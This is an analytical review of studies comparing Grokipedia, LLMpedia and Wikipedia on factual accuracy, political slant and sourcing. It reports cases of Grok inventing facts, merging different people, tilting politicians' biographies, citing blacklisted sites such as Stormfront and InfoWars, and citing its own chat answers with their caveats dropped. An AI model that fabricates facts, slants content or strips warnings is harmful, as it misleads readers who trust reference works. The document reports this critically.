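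A second check could catch many false refutations. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) audits AI-written research papers against the originals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first sorts claims into supported, neutral and contradictory. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then re-examines every contradictory claim, using the original paper's source files, code, figures and tables. The method also separates major errors, such as a wrong number, from minor ones, such as imprecise wording. But LLMpedia's audit can count a wrong birthplace and a slightly exaggerated adjective equally.

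Accuracy also depends on which model writes the articles. In the earlier version of the audit, on a sample of subjects that all three models had written about, the true rate was 89.7% for GPT-5-mini, 83.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 77.6% for Llama 3.3. On samples of subjects each model chose itself, the rates fell to 82.3%, 75.0% and 67.0%. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. When the researchers let GPT-5-mini reason for longer before writing, its false rate rose from 4.5% to 8.2%, which they attributed to extra speculative detail.

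### Grokipedia and LLMpedia on the same subjects

To compare the two encyclopedias, the researchers took 1,000 of the most-edited English Wikipedia articles that also had a Grokipedia entry. GPT-5-mini wrote an article on each subject from memory, and the judge checked both versions. The results against Wikipedia are below, with the unverifiable rates calculated by subtracting the true and false rates from 100%.

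| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| False rate | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable rate | 13.2% | 19.1% |

Grokipedia's true rate was 6.9 points lower. Refuted claims account for one point of that gap, and claims that Wikipedia neither confirms nor refutes account for the other 5.9. xAI built Grokipedia to add material from the rest of the internet, so an audit against Wikipedia was bound to find more of these unresolved claims. The gap shrank to 2.9 points against web evidence, which can confirm some facts that Wikipedia omits.

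The result is still unflattering to Grokipedia, which would have been expected to lead because Grok could search the web and copy Wikipedia's text, while GPT-5-mini could do neither. The earlier version of the paper also had LLMpedia ahead, by 14.0 points when checked against Wikipedia and 10.5 when checked against web evidence. The order has stayed the same since then, but the size of the gap has changed.

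In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski tested their own system. They chose the subjects, the judge and the evidence. None of the 129 claims in their human check came from Grokipedia. The judge and GPT-5-mini are both OpenAI models, so the judge might match GPT-5-mini's phrasing with evidence more easily than Grok's. Anyone, including xAI, could use the published articles to repeat the comparison with a different judge.

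Article length may also have affected the audit. In the earlier comparison, Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,245 words and LLMpedia's 2,016, but the judge took at most ten claims from each article, so it examined a much smaller part of each Grokipedia article. If most of those claims came from the introductions, where Grokipedia stays closest to Wikipedia, the audit would have missed the parts that Grok changed most.

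Heavily edited subjects are also a poor sample of an encyclopedia. The comparison follows the choice of subjects in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), which warns that they over-represent prominent and controversial topics. Models have plenty of text to learn from on such topics, and auditors have plenty of evidence. The audit covered about one in 6,000 of Grokipedia's entries.

### Wikipedia as a yardstick

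An audit against Wikipedia measures agreement with Wikipedia, so the judge will mark a claim as refuted if Grok has corrected a Wikipedia mistake and as supported if Grok has copied the mistake. Wikipedia's gaps are a bigger problem for this kind of audit than its mistakes, because they leave so many claims undecided.

Some undecided claims are correct details from specialist books or local newspapers, and others are inventions. Inventions often end up undecided because reference works don't list things that never happened. For example, in Grokipedia's article about Adair, Grok credited him with an award from Manhattan College that he never won. A list of the awards he did win doesn't rule out another, so a careful judge would have to call the claim insufficient. The false rate of 1.2% for GPT-5-mini therefore probably understates how much it made up.

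Researchers could narrow the uncertainty considerably by having specialists check a random sample of the undecided claims in archives and books, or by contacting the people concerned. GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects Wikipedia covers would be about 96% accurate if nine in ten of those claims were right, and about 84% accurate if half were.

None of these measures counts what an article leaves out. *LLMPEDIA* acknowledges that an article can score highly on precision and still be incomplete or unbalanced. Grokipedia's SpaceX entry, which long omitted the company's stock-market launch in June 2026, could have passed a check of every sentence in it, because an omission leaves no claim on the page to mark as wrong.

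Checking claims one at a time also misses conflicts between them. Chappell (2025), reporting for the American public broadcaster NPR, noticed that Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia correctly gave the size of the English edition in October 2025 as more than 7 million articles, but further down the page gave "over 6.8 million" for the same month. A judge who read each statement literally would accept both, since 7 million is over 6.8 million, but a reader would wonder which figure to use.

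### Errors found by close reading

Adair counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about his journalism career, or about one for every 175 words, despite its "fact-checked by Grok" label. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have invented, such as the award and the claim that PolitiFact began by checking the Tampa mayor's race. A search for hallucinations alone would have missed the other 25, which had different causes. Comparing ten of the article's claims with Wikipedia's 700 words on Adair would probably have caught very few of the errors.

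The other article, which merged him with the baseball coach, had so many errors that he gave up counting. It credited him with 19 years in minor-league baseball and a season of 20 home runs, followed by a degree from Arizona State University, the founding of PolitiFact and a Pulitzer Prize. A claim-level audit can miss this kind of mistake because each sentence may be true of somebody, even though the man the article describes never existed. If the search returns a page about the coach, the judge could confirm much of the baseball career and leave the claims about journalism undecided. The article might then get a middling true rate and a false rate near zero.

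These mergers also occur outside baseball. In February 2026, *LLMPEDIA* found a Grokipedia entry that combined a politician with a basketball player, another that gave conflicting facts from the lives of different people, and a third that blended three men named Martin Schmidt. These examples don't show how common the mistake is. It should be most frequent for people who have ordinary names and little written about them, and an audit of heavily edited topics includes few such people.

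Some mistakes are harder to notice because the wrong answer is plausible. Richard Evans's entry gave him the wrong doctoral supervisor and the wrong predecessor in his Cambridge professorship. Both men it named were real historians, so someone who knew the field only slightly might have found the names reassuring.

Many of the problems PolitiFact found in Grokipedia concerned references. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, found that the entry on "Monday" was a 96% match for Wikipedia's, according to a plagiarism checker, but had dropped all 22 of its references. The entry on the "culminating point", a concept in military theory, cited the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book. These faults make an article harder to check, but not necessarily less accurate.

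The sentence about the death of Feist's father belongs with them. He was still alive when the cited article appeared, so the sentence had no valid source, but the date of death it gave may be correct. An audit that retrieved its own evidence would not have checked the citation and might have found the sentence to be true.

Human fact-checkers also make mistakes. PolitiFact wrote in a review of Grokipedia that it had the order of the Nobel Prize presentations wrong. PolitiFact retracted that claim on 5 December 2025 because the physics prize is traditionally presented first. Al Jazeera had reprinted the review as *What's Grokipedia, Musk's AI-powered rival to Wikipedia?* (2025) about three weeks before the correction.

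### What subject experts add

People who know a subject well can judge claims that neither Wikipedia nor the vetted websites settle. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025) reviews an entry on poetry whose lines are structured by repeated opening sounds. The reviewer, an enthusiast for the form's modern revival, found the entry surprisingly accurate but "dangerously almost accurate". The entry often cited the reviewer's own work, which limits how much the praise is worth, since a specialist is likely to agree with facts taken from their own writing.

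Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and later became one of its critics, looked for patterns in the first version of Grokipedia. His *Grokipedia* traces several inaccuracies to bad sources that Grok had followed. Grok didn't use the judgement that would lead a person to doubt one source when another contradicted it. Sanger suggests that the system list the points it is unsure of and put them to people who know the subject. This might help with conflicting sources, but Grok would have to recognise when it is uncertain, which it evidently did not do with the two Bill Adairs.

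Experts also overlook errors when nobody tells them what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions. Without a checklist, only one to three of them mentioned any specific type of hallucination. One noticed invented citation details only because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. With a checklist of error types, five experts found invented citation details. The answers weren't encyclopedia entries, but the result suggests that a specialist who reads an entry without a checklist will find only some of its errors, so Adair's count of 32 may well be too low.

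Several of these readers also found things to praise. Besides liking the obscure details, Adair thought Grok could add balance where a Wikipedia article lacks criticism of its subject. An audit against Wikipedia gives Grokipedia no credit for such additions, because the judge labels any criticism missing from Wikipedia as unverifiable, whether it is genuine or invented.

Checking each claim against the source the entry cites would help to separate the two, at least where the source is sound. *What did Elon change?* left this check to future work, and the LLMpedia audit always looks for its own evidence instead.

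## Political slant: how it is measured and where it comes from

An encyclopedia article can take a side through its choice of facts and words, even if it contains no false sentences. In April 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law that bans abortion once a doctor can detect a heartbeat. Wikipedia reports that he signed it. Koch and Posztos (2026) point out in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* that Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A claim-level audit could mark both sentences as true and miss the difference.

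Musk's complaint about Wikipedia was largely political. Chappell reports that he called it "Wokepedia" in December 2024. Researchers have therefore mostly asked whether Grokipedia's articles are to the right of Wikipedia's on the same subjects. On average they are, but the studies disagree about which subjects and people the difference affects.

### Three ways to measure slant

One way to measure slant is to train a small language model on text of known political leaning, have it score every sentence in an article, and average the scores. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles. The classifier scores a sentence near 0 if it resembles left-leaning journalism and near 1 if it resembles right-leaning journalism. In earlier tests, it correctly classified 81% of left-leaning articles and 89% of right-leaning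 ones.

Encyclopedias differ from newspapers, though, and some of the classifier's ratings of the gun control articles are odd. It rated as left-leaning a Grokipedia sentence that gives the death toll of the Sandy Hook school shooting and mentions the calls for federal action that followed. It rated as right-leaning a Wikipedia sentence that reports the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that gun control may be morally wrong. A neutral article could contain both sentences. The classifier evidently responds to subject matter and reported opinions as well as to slant. It also rates each sentence separately, so it misses any rebuttal in the next one.

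A general-purpose model can read a whole article and judge whether it is neutral, but the model has political leanings of its own and probably learned what an encyclopedia should sound like from Wikipedia. For this reason, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used four models from different companies as judges. Anthropic's Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while the Chinese model DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. One judge's rate is therefore weak evidence of how neutral an encyclopedia is, but it is still useful to compare the same judge's rates for two encyclopedias.

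Researchers can also measure slant from an article's references instead of its wording. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, scored each news outlet based on the politics of its social media audience, then averaged the scores of the outlets each article cites. This avoids having a model interpret political language. But the scores cover mainly widely shared news sites, so books, journals and government documents are mostly excluded. The score is also the same whether an article cites a conservative newspaper for an election result or to contradict it.

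### Politicians' biographies

Koch and Posztos made the most detailed comparison, using a sentence classifier called Political DEBATE. For each sentence, it estimates the probability that "the author of this text supports conservatives", and separately that the author supports liberals. For the DeWine sentence, the first probability was 0.000005 on Wikipedia and 0.9999996 on Grokipedia. They define an article's lean as

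lean = average probability for "supports conservatives" − average probability for "supports liberals"

and the lean shift as Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's. If every probability were close to 0 or 1, a shift of 0.125 would mean that one more sentence in eight read as if a conservative supporter had written it.

A February 2026 comparison covered the biographies of 1,162 American politicians, from Andrew Jackson onwards. Of the 572 Republican biographies, 89% were further right on Grokipedia, by an average of 0.126. Of the 590 Democratic ones, 53% were further right, but the average shift was only 0.001. Across all 98,013 matched biographies, including those of people outside politics, the average shift was 0.002.

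They repeated the comparison on 8 November 2026, five days after the midterm elections, and added 452 current politicians and candidates, for a total of 1,614. Grok appears to have rewritten part of the encyclopedia between the two comparisons, but the shifts for the original politicians were almost the same, at 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats.

Koch and Posztos tested whether Grok favours Republicans, as party averages could suggest. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, they compared each one's lean in the two encyclopedias with a score called DW-NOMINATE, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to about +1 for the most conservative. Political scientists calculate the score from recorded votes in Congress, so it doesn't depend on either encyclopedia's wording. The lean rose by 0.437 per unit of the score on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia,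 so the same difference in voting record corresponded to about twice as large a difference in lean on Grokipedia.

The shift depended on voting record, even among members of the same party. If Grok simply favoured Republicans, moderates in the party should have gained about as much as hardliners, and Democrats should have lost. The ratio between the two slopes was 2.08 overall and stayed between 1.94 and 2.33 within each party, in the February data alone, and in the third of pairs where the two articles were closest in length. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia moves the most liberal politicians' biographies to the left and the most conservative ones' to the right.

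The stretch is lopsided, however. Their fitted line is

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

which gives a shift of 0.203 to the right for a politician at +0.6, but only 0.069 to the left for one at −0.6. The shift is zero at about −0.3, a score typical of mainstream Democrats. That explains why Democratic biographies split almost evenly between left and right shifts. The findings count against simple party favour, but they don't make Grokipedia even-handed.

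Koch and Posztos also checked whether Musk's political allies were treated more favourably. America PAC, the campaign group he funds, reported spending more than $270 million in the 2024 and 2026 elections. The 27 Republicans in races where it had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test can rule out only an extra shift of more than about 0.07, half the usual Republican shift.

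Vlahos and colleagues looked beyond the United States, starting with a database of government members in 177 countries and keeping 1,394 politicians who had suitable articles in both encyclopedias. Experts had already scored the politicians' parties on nine scales, including economic policy, immigration and equality for LGBT people. Four models rated each article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. The table gives the share of articles each model rated neutral.

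| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok-4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% |

All four models rated Wikipedia articles neutral more often than Grokipedia articles, including Grok, which is made by the company behind Grokipedia. Articles that weren't neutral were usually favourable to their subjects, and more so on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's ratings rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation a politician's party was further to the right on economic policy, and fell by 0.10 for each standard deviation it was more supportive of LGBT equality. On Wikipedia, economic policy made no significant difference, while support for LGBT equality raised the rating by 0.08 and openness to immigration by 0.04. These are small effects on a five-point scale. The analysis also uses party scores, so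 politicians who disagree with their party get the wrong score.

Introductions matter too, because many readers go no further. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* used a model to identify sentences that praised the subject in the introductions of 374 popular pages. Pages with more praise on Wikipedia generally had more on Grokipedia too, but the match was weakest for US politics. Grokipedia's introductions to Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, were more flattering than Wikipedia's and mentioned less controversy. Most of the outliers the paper names are Republicans or Trump allies, which is consistent with the larger Republican shift in Koch and Posztos's data.

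### Contested topics and cited news outlets

The evidence is more limited for topics than for people. Eibl and colleagues compared one pair of articles on each of six divisive American issues: abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. On average, Grokipedia's sentences scored further right on all six, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Most articles in both encyclopedias still fell on the left half of the scale, but Grokipedia's averages for cannabis and gun control were about 0.6, slightly right of the middle.

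Grokipedia's scores were also more often split into a left-leaning group and a right-leaning group. An average can hide this split, since an article made up of strongly worded sentences from both sides may score the same as a bland one. Eibl and colleagues then looked at the first 18% of each article, which earlier research found is about how much of a web page people read. Left-leaning sentences appeared in similar positions in both encyclopedias, but right-leaning ones tended to appear earlier in Grokipedia. With only twelve articles, one unusual page could change any of these results.

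Mohammadi and Yasseri used a much larger sample of 17,790 pairs of heavily edited articles, downloaded in November 2025. About a third of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, and the political slant of their sources had hardly changed. The other 66% differed more in their text and on average cited news outlets further to the right, though many individual articles shifted left. These rewritten articles still cited mostly left-leaning outlets.

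News sources shifted furthest right in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. Articles on politics were among the most heavily rewritten, but their news sources shifted less.

### Where the findings conflict

The studies agree on the direction of the average difference but not on what counts as the middle. Eibl and colleagues describe both encyclopedias as mainly left-leaning, while the AI judges rated Grokipedia as favouring the economic right. The first result depends on where a classifier trained on newspapers happens to put its midpoint. Koch and Posztos avoid this problem by interpreting only the differences between the two encyclopedias.

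The conflict over liberal politicians is harder to resolve. In Koch and Posztos's data, the most liberal members of Congress got biographies that sounded more liberal, as if a sympathiser had written them. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia treats politicians from socially liberal parties less favourably. They studied many countries and separated social from economic policy, while Koch and Posztos used a single voting score that combines much of both. The studies also measure different things, since a sentence can sound liberal without praising the politician it describes. Running both methods on the same American biographies would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

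*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* found that the rewrite left the structure of articles largely unchanged. The study reduced each text to a network of who does what to whom, so a sentence in which Senator Mark Kelly credits Trump for a peace deal becomes a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. More than three-quarters of the people and organisations had similar balances of support and conflict in both encyclopedias. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because the method could easily miss the kind of wording that a sentence classifier picks up. Calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate", for example, adds no link between two actors.

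Differences between versions of Grokipedia probably don't explain the disagreements. The articles that Vlahos and colleagues studied shrank from an average of 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2, but Koch and Posztos found almost the same shifts before and after the apparent rewrite in March.

### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that xAI told Grok to write this way. An earlier version of Mohammadi and Yasseri's paper, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, suggested that Grokipedia's creators might have chosen the rightward shift, because it was concentrated in certain contested articles. It added that outsiders couldn't check this because the prompts are secret. The published paper omits the suggestion. A general instruction to correct left-wing bias could explain the constant of 0.067 in Koch and Posztos's equation, which moves everyone to the right, but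 it wouldn't by itself explain why the most liberal politicians moved left.

Grok's choice of sources could explain that. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia had largely dropped Wikipedia's limits on sources, especially in articles about elected officials and controversial topics. Politicians' own websites and friendly media describe them as their supporters do. If Grok summarises such pages and keeps some of their wording, it will make conservatives sound more conservative and liberals more liberal, even if nobody instructed it to do so. Researchers could test this by comparing each biography's political lean with that of the pages it cites.

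The slant might also come from Grok's training. Studies of Grok's politics disagree, according to Vlahos and colleagues. Some place it with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found that it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Developers can shift a model's politics with further training, so the results may depend on which version was tested. Grok-4 rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, so it could apparently detect some of the slant. This makes instructions or sources a slightly more likely cause than a bias the model can't detect.

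Koch and Posztos tentatively suggest that Grok writes about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. Language models are good at imitating groups of people, and a biography of a conservative may prompt a model to write like a conservative. This explanation fits the Republican biographies well, where the average probability that the author supports conservatives rose by 0.129 and the probability for liberals rose by only 0.002. It fits the Democratic biographies less well, because the probability rose by 0.044 for conservatives and 0.043 for liberals. If Grok were writing only as Democratic supporters would, only the probability for liberals should have risen.

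The classifier may also be detecting how much an article discusses a politician's positions, since a longer discussion will contain more political sentences even if the writer takes no side. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't separate describing a position from supporting it, and propose having people label individual sentences. They also don't know whether other models would produce the same pattern. LLMpedia's published articles on American politicians could be used for a first test, since GPT-5-mini wrote them from memory under an instruction to be neutral.

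### A controlled test with assigned personas

*LLMPEDIA* had already tested how much instructions alone can change an encyclopedia. Three models wrote about the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon, each under three personas, which were short instructions about editorial stance. The neutral persona asked for evidence-based writing without advocacy. The left-leaning one told the model to "foreground issues of structural inequality and marginalized perspectives", and the conservative one to stress "institutional continuity, traditional values, and established social order". The persona also applied when the model planned its headings and chose which subjects to cover next.

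For each model and topic, the researchers sampled 30 subjects that had an article under every persona. They counted words from 24 fixed lists and compared the counts per 1,000 words between versions of the same article. Three models, three topics, three pairs of personas and 24 lists make 648 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 32 of these would look significant by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by 648. 37 differences were still significant.

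In articles on Dutch colonisation, the personas differed most in their criticism of colonial rule. The left-leaning persona used 5.6 more words per 1,000 from a list including "exploitation" and "plunder" than the conservative persona did. In articles on civil rights, the left-leaning persona mentioned Malcolm X and student activists more often, while the conservative persona gave more space to Lincoln and Congress. The persona could also change how an article was organised. GPT-5-mini used almost entirely different section headings under each persona, but Llama 3.3 mostly kept the same ones.

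Precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas on the same model and topic. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that a persona changes what an article covers but not how often it is right. That conclusion may be too strong, because precision leaves out claims the judge couldn't settle. On Dutch colonisation, 27.9% of GPT-5-mini's claims were unverifiable under the left-leaning persona and 19.4% under the conservative one. The audited subjects differed between the personas, which may account for some of that gap.

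Word lists are also a crude measure. The conservative list for civil rights includes "reverend", "dr" and "king", so an article scores as more conservative every time it names Martin Luther King. The neutral persona sometimes scored higher than a political persona on the list for the opposing side, partly because the lists include so many ordinary words.

The researchers had expected little political effect on Babylon, their neutral topic, but the conservative persona used 2.8 more words per 1,000 about kings, battles and conquest than the left-leaning one. Histories commonly differ in how much they cover these subjects, so a reader might not recognise the difference as political. In a further test with two models, the researchers found five significant differences on *One Piece*, a Japanese comic about pirates, but only one on quantum physics.

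The experiment shows that a sentence or two of instructions can slant thousands of articles while leaving most checkable claims intact. xAI could have produced Grokipedia's slant this way, but the experiment can't show that it did.

### Is Wikipedia itself biased?

A rightward shift from Wikipedia would be an improvement if Wikipedia leaned left to begin with. The main recent evidence that it does is Rozado (2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado took 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names, from existing lists and measured whether Wikipedia used each in positive, neutral or negative contexts. Right-of-centre public figures appeared in somewhat more negative contexts than left-of-centre ones. This held for American presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors and journalists, and for Western prime ministers.

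Rozado calls the tendency mild to moderate. He found no sign of it for British members of parliament or American think tanks, as RealClearInvestigations (2024) also reported. Bayer (2024) reviewed the report for Wikipedia's newsletter in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* and credited it with "ample quantitative evidence". But the negative tone doesn't prove that editors were unfair. An accurate account of a scandal or criminal conviction uses negative words, so the method would need an independent measure of how each politician had behaved.

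In older research, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu searched some 70,000 Wikipedia articles on US politics for phrases that one party uses more than the other. They found that the collection's average slant had shrunk over time. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* explains that revisions to existing articles contributed only slightly, and that most of the change came from newer articles that were less biased or leaned the other way. This weakens the common defence that editors gradually remove bias from each page, although a later study by the same researchers found less bias in articles with more revisions.

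Other critics blame the slant on Wikipedia's ratings of news sources. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* complains that editors rate almost all conservative American media as unreliable, while the Chinese state outlets China Daily and Xinhua get a middling rating. If so, editors could follow the rules and still produce slanted articles. Defenders can answer that the ratings concern accuracy and that some outlets publish more falsehoods than others. Grokipedia offers a partial test, because Grok doesn't have to follow the ratings. The articles it rewrote from Wikipedia still cited mostly left-leaning outlets. This suggests that the ratings aren't the only reason for Wikipedia's mix of sources, though Grok may have kept many of the original references.

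Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, argues that its editors have changed what they mean by neutrality. He says Wikipedia has abandoned its original policy of treating competing views fairly and now presents an establishment, left-leaning view as settled. He wants it to abolish its source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject. Wikipedia's current rules require editors to give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, so people who distrust those sources will see bias even in an article that follows the rules.

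Others reply that some bias is unavoidable but that readers can see and challenge it. Two experts interviewed by the German broadcaster DW took this position and doubted that Grokipedia yet had the same checks. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), Mohammadi similarly argues that AI leaves bias in place and makes it harder to see where it comes in. DiResta observes that Wikipedia's opponents now build rivals with their own rules and definition of a fact, as well as putting pressure on Wikipedia itself. None of this answers Sanger's objection, since a public process can still be one-sided if most participants agree with each other.

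All four AI judges found Wikipedia more neutral than Grokipedia, but 29.7% of their ratings still marked Wikipedia's articles as biased. The judges used a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's policy, which Sanger disputes. When Vlahos and colleagues repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without the definition, 86% stayed exactly the same. The wording of the prompt therefore mattered little, but the judges may still not be independent of Wikipedia, because all four may have absorbed its idea of neutrality in training. The researchers haven't yet compared the ratings with those of human readers. The most useful check would be a panel that included both Wikipedia's defenders and its conservative critics.

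## Citation laundering: how an unsupported claim gains respectable sources

In citation laundering, an unsupported claim gains respectable-looking sources as it spreads. A false or slanted sentence in an encyclopedia becomes harder to challenge once other publications repeat it. Citation laundering often leads to circular sourcing, in which two or more sources appear to confirm each other but share an origin.

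Suppose an AI encyclopedia says that a flood closed a small railway bridge in 1931, and cites a local history that doesn't mention a flood. The claim could gain a better source in four steps.

1. The entry attaches the claim to the local history, a genuine book that few readers will open.
2. Somebody asks a chatbot about the bridge. The chatbot finds the entry, repeats the claim and cites the encyclopedia.
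3. A travel writer takes the flood from the chatbot's answer and puts it in a newspaper article without saying where it came from.
4. An encyclopedia cites the newspaper article as evidence of the flood.

Everyone involved may have acted in good faith. The claim's origin is lost at the third step, because newspapers rarely list their sources. An editor who checks the claim later will find an article that does mention the flood. An accuracy audit based on news sites could even mark the claim as supported.

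### The "Brazilian aardvark"

Long before chatbots, publications repeated unsupported claims from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia then cited those publications as evidence. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He had invented the name after he and his brother mistook coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil. *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*, by Eric Randall, told the story in the New Yorker in 2014. By then the Independent, the Daily Mail and a university-press book had used the name, and Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 Telegraph piece as evidence for it.

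Wikipedia's edit history dated the coati's nickname to July 2008, and Randall found no earlier mention of it online. The web comic xkcd had named this kind of loop "citogenesis" in 2011. The coati is an unusual example because a nickname becomes real if enough people use it, while an invented event such as a flood stays false however often it is repeated.

### What Grokipedia cites

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often argued about. They rate some as generally reliable and others as generally unreliable, and blacklist a few. *What did Elon change?* used the list to compare the first release of Grokipedia with the matching Wikipedia articles.

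| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations of blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for entries without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The ninefold difference between 0.6% and 5.5% partly reflects the number of citations. Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia, and the share of them that went to blacklisted sources was 3.75 times as high before rounding. Together, these two differences would make blacklisted citations about seven times as common per article. Among entries on controversial topics, 21.7% cited at least one blacklisted source and 85.5% cited at least one that Wikipedia rates generally unreliable.

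Musk would be unlikely to accept Wikipedia's editors as judges of his encyclopedia, so the researchers repeated the comparison with scores that combine several sets of expert ratings of news sites. The result was similar. Sites with the lowest scores, between 0 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, received 12,522 citations on Grokipedia. These are only 0.03% of its total, but that is three times Wikipedia's share. They include 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars, neither of which Wikipedia cites. Neither the editors' ratings nor the expert scores cover most of the sources the two encyclopedias use.

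Indicator, a publication on digital deception, previewed the same data and counted 2.6 million citations of sites that Wikipedia has rated unreliable, blacklisted or deprecated. Mantzarlis worked on both the preview and the paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

An article about a conspiracy theory can legitimately cite a bad source to show who spread the theory. Grokipedia's entry on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that falsely links a series of deaths to Bill and Hillary Clinton, cites InfoWars for the fact that InfoWars published lists of the dead. But the next sentence, again citing only InfoWars, describes such lists as "drawing on public records and witness accounts". The entry is repeating a conspiracy site's account of its own research as if it were established.

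### What kinds of authority stand behind the articles

A reputable source can still have had little checking before publication. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert collected 1,000 of the most-revised Wikipedia articles with a Grokipedia counterpart. For the October 2026 revision of *Epistemic Substitution*, they used a Google model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types of source.

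| Type of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Corporate | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| NGOs and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| User-generated | 1.4% | 6.6% |

The academic share was lower on Grokipedia in all four broad subject areas. In history and society it was 14%, against 36% on Wikipedia. The categories don't measure accuracy. A government census, for example, is a better source for a town's population than most journal articles. But companies' accounts of themselves and social media posts are usually published without outside review.

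*What did Elon change?* seems to contradict the finding on academic sources. It counted 19 academic websites among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most, but only two in Wikipedia's top 100. The two studies counted different things, though. About a tenth of the Wikipedia citations in *Epistemic Substitution* link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. That study classified each book by what it is, whereas a count of websites misses these books. Its sample also includes only heavily revised articles, where Wikipedia's volunteers have had years to add scholarly references.

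The labels are less certain for borderline citations. A second model, from Anthropic, agreed with the first on 81.8% of 400 citations. When two people labelled citations on which the models had disagreed, they agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Mislabelling may therefore explain the small difference in opinion pieces, but the academic gap is probably too large for that.

Grokipedia's citation density also varies little from article to article. Its articles average 21.8 citations per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 5.5, while Wikipedia's average 34.0, with a standard deviation of 16.0. *Epistemic Substitution* describes Grokipedia's pattern as consistent with a "mechanical quota", although it can't show that xAI set one. Wikipedia editors tend to demand a source where they doubt a claim. If Grok adds a footnote every fifty words or so whatever the subject, readers can infer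 little from a footnote about how well anyone checked the sentence.

### The missing credit to Wikipedia

Grok copied or adapted much of the first release from Wikipedia, yet its reference lists cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, or about once in 100,000 citations. The stray words "can't cite Wiki" in some entries suggest Grok had an instruction not to cite Wikipedia. Encyclopedias usually avoid citing one another, and Wikipedia doesn't accept its own articles as sources. The rule makes sense when the writer has consulted the original documents.

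A footnote can mislead when the writer copied it from an encyclopedia. If a Wikipedia editor misreads a newspaper report and Grok copies the sentence with its footnote, the Grokipedia entry appears to be based on the report itself. Nothing beside the sentence shows that the misreading began on Wikipedia. A reader who compares the two encyclopedias will find that they agree and cite the same report.

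The Wikipedia notice partly solves this problem for the entries that carry it. If Grok copied a sentence without the notice and Wikipedia's editors later correct the original, a reader of the copy has no link to the correction. A chatbot that finds both pages also lacks that link, and may treat one editor's statement as two separate statements.

### Grok as its own source

Grokipedia's first release also had 1,050 citations of conversations with the Grok chatbot that X users had shared. One was in the introduction to the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The entry said that he governed after a 1999 food contamination scandal had damaged public trust. The footnote led to a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer ended by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative", a warning that Grokipedia left out.

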